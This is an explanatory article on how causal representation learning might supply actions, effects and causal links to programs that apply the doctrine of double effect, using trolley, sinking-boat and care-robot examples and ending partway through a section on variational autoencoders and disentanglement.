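# Causal representation learning as a source of variables for moral reasoning about actions and their effects

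## Causal models, learned variables and the doctrine of double effect

In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to recover causally related variables, and the mechanisms linking them, from raw recordings such as images and video. Some moral principles require variables of this kind. Under the doctrine of double effect, whether a person may perform an act depends on which effects the act causes, which of those effects are means to others, and which of them the person intends. Programs that apply the doctrine already exist, but a person has to enter the actions and effects by hand. The question is how far learned causal variables could replace these manual entries.

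A camera at a railway junction films a runaway trolley heading towards five people who cannot get off the main track. A bystander pulls a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. The camera records these events as grids of numbers. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and no single one means "lever pulled" or "one person dies". Human viewers derive those descriptions from the pixels without noticing, and a program must also derive them to judge the bystander.

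### Double effect in plain words

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that the defender does not intend the killing. Many people think a bystander may pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but that it would be wrong to push somebody in front of the trolley to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. On the double-effect explanation, the death on the side track does not help save the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty, whereas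 pushing saves them only because the trolley hits the person pushed.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a harmful side effect is permissible only if the good is large enough to outweigh it, and plausible versions also require agents to look for less harmful ways of reaching the goal. The doctrine therefore does not justify a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the death is unintended. Traditional Catholic statements of the doctrine list four conditions that include these requirements. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine explains the trolley cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1985 paper is a source for them, argued in 2008 that the bystander should not pull the lever.

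We can ask what a program needs to apply the doctrine without settling that dispute. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes one such program, Juno, a re-implementation of an earlier system called HERA. The paper's example is a smart home that controls the lights while the house is on fire in the dark. Juno did not learn the causal relations it uses. The developers wrote them by hand as "common sense" relations, such as that turning on the lights results in the lights being on.

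### Structural causal models

The usual mathematical form for such relations is the structural causal model: a set of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and outside influences. Three variables are enough for the junction. Let L be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, T be 1 if the trolley takes the side track, and D be 1 if a person on the side track dies. The equations are:

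- L := B, where B is the bystander's decision
- T := L × S, where S is 1 if the switch works
- D := T × P, where P is 1 if somebody is standing on the side track

B, S and P are the outside influences. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, never the reverse. Drawn as a graph, the model is a chain of arrows from L to T to D. Suppose that the three influences are independent of one another, that bystanders pull the lever half the time, that the switch works nine times in ten, and that someone is on the side track half the time.

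An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, they set the flame regardless of the gas knob, and the meat cooks according to the new flame while the knob stays where it was. At the junction, a worker who wedges the rails so that the trolley must stay on the main track replaces T := L × S with T := 0. Bystanders still pull the lever half the time. But if we see the trolley stay on the main track without an intervention, that is good evidence that nobody pulled the lever, and the probability that somebody did falls from one in two to one in eleven.

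A statistical model that captures only associations cannot separate these two situations. In an example from *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the same case if some variable had taken another value. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, set out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard three-step procedure. It can be applied, for example, to the day when L, T and D were all 1.

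1. Infer the outside influences from what happened. The trolley changed track and somebody died, so the switch was working and there was a person on the side track: S = 1 and P = 1.
2. Intervene on the variable in question, here by setting L to 0.
3. Recompute the rest with the inferred influences held fixed. T becomes 0 and D becomes 0.

The person on the side track would have lived if the bystander had not pulled the lever, so the pull is a but-for cause of the death. Before the event, the model could only have predicted the result of an intervention, namely that pulling the lever would kill someone with probability 0.45.

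To include the five, we add a variable F, which is 1 if they survive, with the equation F := T. D and F both depend on T and neither depends on the other, which is the pattern of a side effect. If the bystander had pushed someone instead, the survival of the five would depend on what happened to that person, and the arrows would form a chain. Philosophers call the question of whether the death belongs in that chain, or only the impact of a body on the trolley, the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it. In a causal model, the answer depends in part on whether "impact" and "death" are separate variables, so the choice of variables can affect the moral judgment.

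An intervention in a causal model is an operation on equations, while pulling a lever is an event in the world, so someone also has to decide which events count as which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with an invented dialogue. Sofia, who believes that A causes B, tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well. If she may always reply this way, no experiment can refute her model. The same problem arises at the railway junction if the lever is rusty and pulling it makes a screech that sends the man on the side track running. The equations cannot determine whether the bystander has set only L or has also changed P with the same pull, and an assessment of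 the act depends on this.

### From pixels to variables

So far the variables have come for free. In causal representation learning they are latent causal variables: nobody records them directly, and a method must infer them from observations. The standard set-up is

x = g(z)

where x is the observation, z is the list of latent causal variables, and g is the mixing function, the process that turns causal variables into observations. At the junction x is a frame of video, z includes L, T and D, and g covers everything that happens between the state of the scene and the pixel values, including the light and the lens. A structural causal model produces z. The learner sees many examples of x and knows neither g nor z. Komanduri and colleagues list three things for it to find: the causal variables, the graph of arrows among them, and the mechanisms that generate each variable from its direct causes.

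The encoder is the learned function that maps an observation back to a list of numbers, and that list is the observation's representation. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, compare representations to the factors in factor analysis, a statistical technique that explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities. Most of the theory assumes that different values of z always give different observations, since otherwise no encoder could tell them apart. A parked wagon that hides the side track from the camera breaks this assumption, because the frame is the same whether or not anyone is standing on that track.

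Moran and Aragam argue against treating pixels as the variables because intervening on a pixel is generally not meaningful in applications. Changes in pixels also correspond poorly to changes in the scene. When a finger moves and a cube falls, as in an illustration from Schölkopf and colleagues, the positions of two objects change, along with a great many pixels. If someone nudges the camera, every pixel may change even though nothing in the scene has moved.

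Even without pixels, the same event can be described at many levels. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, contrast two true accounts of a broken vase. One explains the break by kinetic energy, localized stress and the propagation of cracks. The other is that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Applying double effect requires variables at the level of the cat, and x = g(z) does not by itself favour that level over the level of the cracks.

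### Identifiability

A learner that reproduces every frame from its representation without error has not necessarily found the lever, because quite different variables, combined with a suitably different mixing function, can produce exactly the same frames. Identifiability rules this out, because it means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the latent variables up to a known and limited ambiguity.

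Komanduri and colleagues give a small example in which identifiability fails. There are two latent variables and two observed ones, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms, each following a standard bell curve. In one model the second latent variable causes the first:

- z₁ = −z₂ + e₁ and z₂ = e₂
- x₁ = −2z₁ + 3z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − 4z₂

In the rival model neither latent variable causes the other:

- z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = e₂
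- x₁ = −5z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 5z₁ − z₂

Substituting the noise terms gives x₁ = −2e₁ + 5e₂ and x₂ = e₁ − 5e₂ for the causal model, and x₁ = −5e₁ + 2e₂ and x₂ = 5e₁ − e₂ for the rival. Swapping the names of the two noise terms and flipping both their signs turns one pair of equations into the other. Both noise terms follow a standard bell curve, which is symmetric, so these changes make no difference to the data. No number of observations of x could therefore show whether there is an arrow between the latent variables, and the arrows distinguish a means from a side effect.

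Causal representation learning usually aims to recover variables up to their order and scale, and some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In an example from Kori and Russo's *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), a robot faces a red block and a blue block, and two models that store the blocks in opposite places can still yield identical predictions and decisions. The ambiguity matters more for moral reasoning, because someone must still identify which coordinate represents the death.

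Lange and Kording think the field worries too much about guarantees. For a world as complex as the human one, they would shift the emphasis from identifiability to "good enough" models that an agent can act on. People do manage with rough causal models, so the argument has force when the aim is to get things done, but it is weaker when the aim is a double-effect verdict. Two models can fit all the observed outcomes and still differ in a causal arrow, and the verdict may depend on that arrow.

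### The 2021 programme

Schölkopf and colleagues set out the field's research programme. They observed that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given. They proposed instead to discover high-level variables from low-level observations, and to place a structural causal model inside a larger learning system whose inputs and outputs may be images. In their sketch, an encoder maps an image to the outside influences, structural equations turn those influences into causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. The system is trained to make this image resemble the original.

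Matching images is not enough to determine the variables, as the two-variable example shows, so the programme adds assumptions about how causes behave. One is that a system's mechanisms are independent modules, meaning that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. This leads to the hypothesis that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms. A representation in which moving one finger changes every coordinate is therefore probably the wrong one. The programme has never promised to recover the variables fully. Which variables a method can extract, and how finely, depends on the interventions and other changes in its data.

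Schölkopf and colleagues had three aims for the programme: representations that separate the underlying causal factors, mechanisms that a system could reuse from one task to another, and "interventional world models", with which an agent could work out the results of its actions before performing them. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) had already borrowed the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's description of thinking as acting in an imagined space. World models matter most of the three for double effect, because a program meant to guide conduct must judge acts that nobody has yet performed.

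Predicting what follows an action is different from knowing what the action causes. According to Kori and Russo, the prediction gives the effect of an intervention if the actions in the data were random, or if no hidden factor influenced both action and outcome. Video of bystanders at a real junction would not meet this condition. If they pull the lever only after checking that the side track is clear, few pulls in the video will be followed by a death, and a model trained on it will predict that pulling the lever rarely kills anyone.

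Researchers are still pursuing this aim. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) tests whether causal structure helps a software agent foresee harm that its action causes one or two steps later. Its opening example is an agent about to run a database migration. The paper also retracts a result from its first version, in which the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run. A reasoner applying the doctrine of double effect would take an empty graph to mean that no effect is a means to any other.

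### Variables, links and intentions

A double-effect reasoner needs variables for the actions and effects, the causal links between them, and the agent's intentions. It also needs moral judgments about which effects are bad and how bad they are, which causal representation learning is not designed to supply. No published system appears to use variables or causal links from a learned representation in such a reasoner, so any view of how well the two would fit is an untested inference from separate bodies of work.

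The nearest attempt, Herlau's (2022) *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, concerns blame. It considers a camper who can camp at a safe site or at an easier one where the campfire will burn down the forest. A pyromaniac will burn it down in any case. An agent that only maximizes reward learns to choose the unsafe site, because the forest is lost either way and that site is easier. Herlau's method penalizes the agent only for outcomes that its own actions cause, and the agent learns to camp safely. The agent learns from experience which variables its actions can influence, but Herlau assumes that the variables, the basic structure of the causal model, and the rule connecting the variables to what the agent observes are given. Causal representation learning would have to provide these.

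Intentions are harder to place in a causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two bombers who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the deaths in order to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber wants to destroy a military target and foresees that the civilians will die. Footage of the two raids could be identical. The model of the junction has no separate variable for the bystander's aim, which is included in B, one of the outside influences that the equations take as given.

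## What a double-effect reasoner takes as input

Developers of double-effect programs enter the bystander's missing aim by hand, along with the actions, effects, causal links, and a number for how good or bad each effect is. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, raises the concern that the agent in HERA, the system that Juno re-implements, cannot change its hand-built causal models in response to new information or a new environment. The inputs differ between programs, so what a learner would have to supply in place of the developers would also differ.

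### The causal agency model

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a software library intended for robots. Its developers write each ethical principle as a logical formula, and a checker works out whether a described situation satisfies it. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, define a utilitarian principle, a Pareto principle and a principle of double effect for it. All of them apply to the same kind of description, a causal agency model, which has six parts:

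- a set A of actions
- a set C of consequences, each of which either happens or does not
- a set F of equations, one for each consequence, with no circular causation
- a list I of what the agent intends by each action
- a function u that gives actions and consequences whole numbers, positive for good and negative for bad
- a set W of options, each of which consists of performing exactly one action

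The workflow is the same for principles the developers added later. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), the user must create a causal agency model before the software can check any formula against it.

For the runaway trolley, let a stand for throwing the switch, c₁ for the death of the one person on the side track, and c₂ for the deaths of the five. Lindner and colleagues use two equations:

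- c₁ := a
- c₂ := not a

In the example, the utilities are u(c₁) = −1 and u(c₂) = −5. Survival counts as good, so u(not c₁) = 1 and u(not c₂) = 5. The agent who throws the switch intends to throw it and to prevent c₂.

This model is cruder than the one for the junction because it links the switch directly to a death, without representing the trolley. Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, object to this shortcut in other double-effect programs. They argue that if killing someone is a built-in effect of pulling a lever, pulling it looks like shooting someone, and a reasoner may class the act as bad in itself. They propose that the lever affect only the trolley's movement and that the program derive the deaths from that movement. They count HERA among the few systems with a mechanism for establishing causal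 relationships, but its published trolley model also takes the shortcut.

HERA uses the but-for test for causation. One fact is a but-for cause of another if both hold in the case at hand, and the second would not hold if an intervention made the first false. An act is then permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
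3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the consequences that the act causes add up to more than zero.

Only the ban on harmful means, in the fourth condition, requires an intervention on an effect. The rest of the list concerns the act, its results, or the values and aims the modeller has entered.

### The switch and the loop

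In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back and rejoins the main track before it reaches the five. The trolley would hit them by that route too, except that the body of the person on the side track stops it. With the same variables, the equations become:

- c₁ := a
- c₂ := not c₁

Lindner and colleagues do not discuss the loop, but their definitions are enough to resolve it. The table gives the values of the two variables under each model, with 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not happen". In the last column, someone throws the switch and an intervention then keeps the person on the side track alive.

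| Model | Switch thrown | Switch left alone | Switch thrown, c₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 | c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 0, c₂ = 0 |
| Loop | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 | c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 |

If the utilities and the stated intention are the same in both versions, and throwing a switch is neutral in itself, then both versions meet every condition except, possibly, the ban on harmful means. The agent intends only the survival of the five, which is good, and the consequences add up to −1 + 5 = 4. In the switch model, the five survive even if the one person does too, so that person's death is not a but-for cause of their survival, and the act is permissible. In the loop model, the five die if the one person survives, so that person's death is a but-for cause of their survival, and the act is impermissible.

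The two models give the same outcomes when someone throws the switch and when nobody does, so records of those two situations are not enough to distinguish the models. The permissible act differs from the impermissible one only in the last column, which describes something that may never have happened.

### The boat and the lie

Lindner and colleagues work through two other dilemmas. In one, a boat is sinking under too much weight. If the crew throw the biggest person overboard, the other three live, and otherwise all four drown. In the equations, the boat sinks if the crew do not throw the person, the biggest person dies if thrown or if the boat sinks, and the other three die if the boat sinks. Throwing the person overboard is permissible because the biggest person would have died anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death.

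The final condition adds up only what the act causes, so it also leaves out the death, and the total is +3, from the survival of the three.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a definition of causation that handles such cases better. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she does not. The bottle would have broken anyway, but Suzy broke it. The definition counts her throw as a cause because it lets us hold some other facts as they actually were, here that Billy did not throw. In the boat case, we can hold fixed that the boat stays afloat. The biggest person would then have lived if not thrown overboard, so throwing them was a cause of their death.

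The verdict stays the same under this change, since 3 − 1 is still positive and the boat stays afloat whether or not the person in the water dies. But if a crew had to throw two people overboard to save one, the verdict would change, because the but-for test would give a total of +1 and the fuller definition would give −1. Lindner and colleagues mention the more elaborate definitions but consider them irrelevant to their purposes. Sarmiento and colleagues regard the difficulty as common in real life, for example when two factories each discharge enough waste to make a village's water undrinkable.

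The other dilemma concerns a care robot whose task is to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. In the model, the lie causes a false belief, which causes motivation, which causes exercise, which causes good health. Health has utility +5 and the false belief −1. The lie is impermissible because the false belief is a bad means to a good end. If the modeller assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead, the lie fails the requirement that the act itself must not be bad.

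In this model, "false belief" is an effect node, just as a death is in the trolley case. Its value depends on what Mr Smith thinks and on whether the robot really would go to the junkyard, and a camera in his living room doesn't directly record either.

### Where the modeller puts the values

The smart-home fire example in *Specifying Agent Ethics* shows how a double-effect reasoner's verdict can depend on one utility value. Dennis and Fisher (2024) wanted the house to turn on the lights and evacuate the residents. In their equations, people could see if the lights were on or it was daytime, and they could leave if they could see and the house had started an evacuation. Safety had utility +10, and having the lights on had utility −1 because it used electricity. In the dark, the lights are a but-for cause of the residents' safety, so the reasoner treated them as a bad means to a good end and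 ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher, who wrote the model, had not foreseen this result.

The developers could not agree on a remedy at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights are then neutral and the electricity use doesn't help anyone leave, so the plan passes.

The same remedy would make the loop case permissible. Suppose "hit" means that the trolley strikes the person on the side track, with hit := a, c₁ := hit and c₂ := not hit. If the modeller assigns the −1 to the death and leaves the hit neutral, the bad effect is again on a side branch. Setting c₁ to 0 leaves the hit in place, so the trolley still stops and the act passes all five conditions. For the loop to fail, the modeller must give the hit its own negative value. Most people would agree that being hit by a trolley is bad, but HERA's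 definitions don't require the modeller to include that value.

The value assigned to survival is also a choice. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, use the same trolley values but concede that survival might deserve 0 instead of a positive number, since it does not improve on being alive already. They leave the matter open because it does not affect their findings about how difficult people find various dilemmas, but it does affect the result of HERA's double-effect test. With survival at 0, the agent has no good consequence to intend and the total for throwing the switch falls from 4 to −1, so even the ordinary switch case becomes impermissible.

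Doing nothing also needs an entry. HERA gives it a separate action variable that never appears in an equation. Lindner and Möllney explain in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that refraining therefore never causes anything, so the model can distinguish causing a death from letting it happen. Many philosophers would dispute that distinction, but the notation builds it in before the checker runs. Lindner and Möllney accept that, in general, a moral judgment depends on how someone has modelled the situation as well as on the principle.

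### Removing a person instead of an event

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) build their system on the event calculus, a logical language for stating which facts hold at which times and which events start or end them. An effect is one of these facts, such as "person 3 is dead", and a utility function gives it a value at each moment. Their conditions for permitting an action resemble HERA's. The action must not be forbidden, its net utility must exceed a chosen threshold, and the agent must intend some good effect and no bad one. No bad effect may be a means to a good one.

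They test differently, though, for whether one effect is a means to a later one. They delete every statement that mentions an entity involved in the earlier effect, then check whether the later effect still comes about. In their simulations a trolley is heading for two people, and the agent can either divert it towards a third person or push that person in front of it. When they delete the third person, the two still live in the diversion scenario because the trolley still changes track, but in the pushing scenario nothing stops the trolley. A theorem prover confirmed that the push breaks the rule against harmful means and that the diversion does not. This was the only condition on which the two scenarios differed.

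Each simulation needed 38 or 39 handwritten formulas, covering things like the trolley's position over time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wrote in the agent's duty to save the two people. The prover derived the agent's intention from this duty, using the rule that agents intend to do what they believe they are obliged to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises, but they note that experimenters also tell human subjects whom to save.

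Their test avoids the closeness problem that HERA has in the loop case. Both "the trolley hits person 3" and "person 3 dies" mention person 3, so deleting that person removes the hit and the death together, and the five are no longer safe. The death therefore counts as a means whether or not the modeller has separated it from the hit.

However, the test goes wrong when both effects involve the same entity, a weakness that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge with the example of a bat hitting a window. Such cases are common in medicine. If a drug makes a patient sick in the morning and cures an infection by the evening, the test would count the sickness as a means to the cure, because there is no cure without the patient, even though the sickness contributes nothing. The test also requires statements about identifiable people and things, which a list of numbers doesn't provide.

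Not everyone agrees that the loop case should fail the double-effect test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite evidence that people typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop case than in the ordinary case. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point to a switch case in which harm serves as a means and most philosophers regard the act as permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect" for such cases, under which the harm may be a means so long as the agent does not intend it. A reasoner that followed Kamm would need to distinguish what an agent uses from what the agent intends.

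### Intentions computed from preferences

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord insist that a system must reveal its intentions before anyone can check it against double effect. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They also reject the idea that intentions follow from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably cannot.

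Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive intentions from utilities together with beliefs about what each action would bring about. They use a structural causal model in which one variable stands for the agent's action. The agent also has an "epistemic state", which assigns a probability to each combination of causal model and outside influences that the agent considers possible, and a utility to each complete description of the outcome. Lotteries are a problem for their definition of intention. They admit that someone who buys a ticket hopes to win the jackpot but does not intend to, and that the definition fits best when actions have nearly certain results.

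They first define a degree of blameworthiness, which does not depend on intention. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

This is how much likelier the outcome is under a than under the alternative. At the junction, pulling the lever kills someone with probability 0.45 and leaving it alone kills nobody on the side track, so δ for that death is 0.45. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then reduce the figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more. They multiply δ by

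(N − max(cost of a′ − cost of a, 0)) / N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The degree of blameworthiness is the largest result over all the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and N is close to the cost of doing so, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death is close to 0.

The probabilities may differ from the agent's own. A doctor who never read a drug's warnings may sincerely believe it is harmless, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities the warnings would have supported. Someone therefore has to decide what the agent should have known.

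Their definition of intention rests on whether the action would still have been worth doing if the agent could have had the result without it. Formally, an agent who performs action *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if O is a subset of some set O′ with two properties. First, if the variables in O′ were fixed at the values *a* would give them, some alternative action would have at least as much expected utility as *a*. Second, no proper subset of O′ meets this condition.

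In the trolley cases, the only alternative to pulling the lever is not pulling it. Suppose the agent wants only to minimize deaths. If the agent pulls the lever, one person dies. The table shows how many people die if the agent does not pull it but one variable takes the value that pulling would have given it.

| Fixed without pulling the lever | Deaths in the switch model | Deaths in the loop model |
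|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The five survive (c₂ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The one person dies (c₁ = 1) | 6 | 1 |

If the five were already safe, the agent would have no reason to pull the lever in either model, so the agent intends to save them. In the switch model, if the person on the side track were going to die anyway, the agent would still pull the lever, because the five would otherwise die too. The agent therefore does not intend the death. (Fixing both variables would also remove the reason to pull, but fixing c₂ alone is enough, which excludes the larger set.) In the loop model, if the person were going to die anyway, that death would stop the trolley, and pulling the lever would gain nothing. The agent therefore intends to affect c₁ and, since death is the only value that pulling can give it, intends the death, and an agent who intends a bad effect fails the test of double effect.

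In HERA, the loop fails because of the equations, regardless of the intentions the modeller has entered. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent's intention changes when the equations change, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

They also find that, in a loop model with separate variables for the hit and the death, the agent intends to hit the person but not to kill them. They conclude that intention depends on the model, including the choice of variables, and suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine the hit without the death. HERA gave the same pair of answers for the loop as long as the hit was neutral.

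The definition gives a stranger result when the agent is unsure whether the loop model or the switch model is right. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to the loop model. If the person on the side track dies and the agent leaves the lever alone, the expected number of deaths is 6 − 5q, which is more than 1 unless q is exactly 1. An agent who is 99% sure that only a death can stop the trolley therefore does not intend the death. If pulling the lever has a small drawback, equivalent to a tenth of a death, the agent intends the death only if q is at least 98%. A little doubt about one arrow in a learned model would be enough for the definition to count the death as unintended.

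Lindner and colleagues treat doubt as a matter of degree by letting a robot hold several causal agency models, each with a probability. They define the robot's belief that an act is permissible as the total probability of the models in which the act is permissible. On that measure, an agent 99% sure of the loop would be 1% sure that pulling the lever is permissible. They have so far applied the idea only to uncertainty about values, but the definition also covers models with different equations.

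When there are more than two actions, someone must also choose which alternatives to compare. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job that pays the same and pleases his parents instead of her.

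### A specification for learned variables

Lindner and colleagues call the need to engineer causal agency models a limitation, and they want robots to acquire the models themselves by observing actions or talking with people. Philosophers also use this format. Rothfus (2025), in *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, represents trolley problems as extended structural causal models, and treats consequentialist and double-effect theories as sharing a decision rule but disagreeing about its inputs. None of these works specifies what a learned representation would have to provide, but the definitions imply six requirements.

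1. The action and each morally relevant effect need separate variables. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that a common class of planning models treats each state of the world as one indivisible item, and that someone must break it into components before a program can separate good effects from bad ones. The number of effects must also stay manageable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that working out intentions is tractable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, and suspect that it is very hard in general.

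2. The variables need discrete values. The but-for test depends on whether an effect occurs, and HERA accepts only true and false. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow more than two values, but an effect still has to have a definite value before anyone can ask whether it would have been different. An encoder that outputs 0.37 for "person dies" has not yet supplied one.

3. The links need directions, and the model must include links between effects as well as from actions to effects. A learner that found every effect of pulling the lever but no arrows among those effects would turn each loop into a switch, and would never find a harmful means. The links must not form a cycle, since both HERA and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude circular causation.

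4. The model must support counterfactuals for a single case, including ones that change an effect and leave the action as it was. An average over many cases is not enough, because the person on one particular boat may have been doomed anyway. There are alternatives to the counterfactual route. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete entities, and they report that Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, who test their own event-calculus system on the trolley problem, avoid counterfactuals on purpose. Sarmiento and colleagues ask whether an event was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each of these methods still needs an explicit account of how one event leads to another.

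5. Each effect needs a value. HERA attaches values to individual effects, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need only a value for each complete outcome, which would not by itself identify a bad means. A robot can learn some values from people. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot starts out not knowing whether cakes or deaths are good. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, and its belief that killing is permissible under double effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The robot already had variables for cake and death. It may also matter who suffers the effect. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, permit a harmful means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself, while Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that HERA's models do not represent the people affected.

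6. The reasoner needs the agent's intentions at the time of the action. A developer can enter them as a list, as in HERA, or derive them from a duty or from preferences and beliefs, and other researchers try to infer them from observed behaviour. If a program is judging its own plan, the goal may already be explicit. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that a classical planning program receives its goal as an input, so that its intention is known from the start.

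## Disentangled representations and the limits of passive observation

A double-effect reasoner needs one variable for the action and another for each morally relevant effect. Before they turned to causality, many machine-learning researchers looked for such variables by compressing unlabelled images. They wanted a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate follows only one underlying factor, and tried to get it by making the coordinates statistically independent. However, independence alone cannot determine the factors, and it is the wrong goal when the factors cause one another.

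### How a variational autoencoder learns

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that turns an image x into a list of numbers, z, and a decoder that turns z back into x. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced a version in which the encoder outputs a range of plausible values for z instead of a single point. For each coordinate of z, the encoder gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve, and together these curves form a distribution, q(z|x). The model also has a prior, p(z), which is the distribution z should follow before anyone has seen an image. The prior is usually a standard bell curve for each coordinate, independent of the others.

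Training should make the observed images probable under the model, which means making log p(x) large. Computing that number exactly would require a sum over every z that might have produced x, which is not feasible when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling maximize a lower bound on it instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is an average over values of z drawn from q(z|x), so the first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Here it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each coordinate. An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero divergence, but its output carries no information about the image. If it locates a trolley precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is about 3.8. This precision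 is worthwhile only if the reconstruction term improves by more than 3.8.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on a batch of images to get μ and σ for each one.
2. Draw random noise ε from a standard bell curve and set z = μ + σε.
3. Decode z and compute the bound.
4. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly in the direction that raises the bound.

The randomness in the second step comes from ε, so the bound is a differentiable function of μ and σ, and gradients can pass back through them to the encoder.

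### Pressure towards independence

Nothing in this procedure favours one meaningful factor per coordinate. The β-VAE, a variant that Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed, multiplies the divergence by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The coordinates are independent under the prior, so a larger β pushes the encoder's output towards independence too. It also limits how much z can record about the image. Because of this limit, the values of β needed for disentangling often make reconstructions less faithful, according to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018). *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the objective never improves as β rises, and links higher values to worse reconstruction and more conditionally independent coordinates.

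Other variants tried to avoid this trade-off. Averaged over all images, the divergence splits into the information that z carries about x and the distance between the overall distribution of z and the prior. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep the original bound and add a penalty only on the total correlation, which is the distance between the overall distribution of z and the one z would have if its coordinates were independent. DIP-VAE penalizes correlations between coordinates more directly.

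### Two sets of factors, one set of images

Suppose a camera films a trolley in changing daylight. Let z₁ be the trolley's position and z₂ the brightness, each following a standard bell curve and independent of the other. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

- w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
- w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

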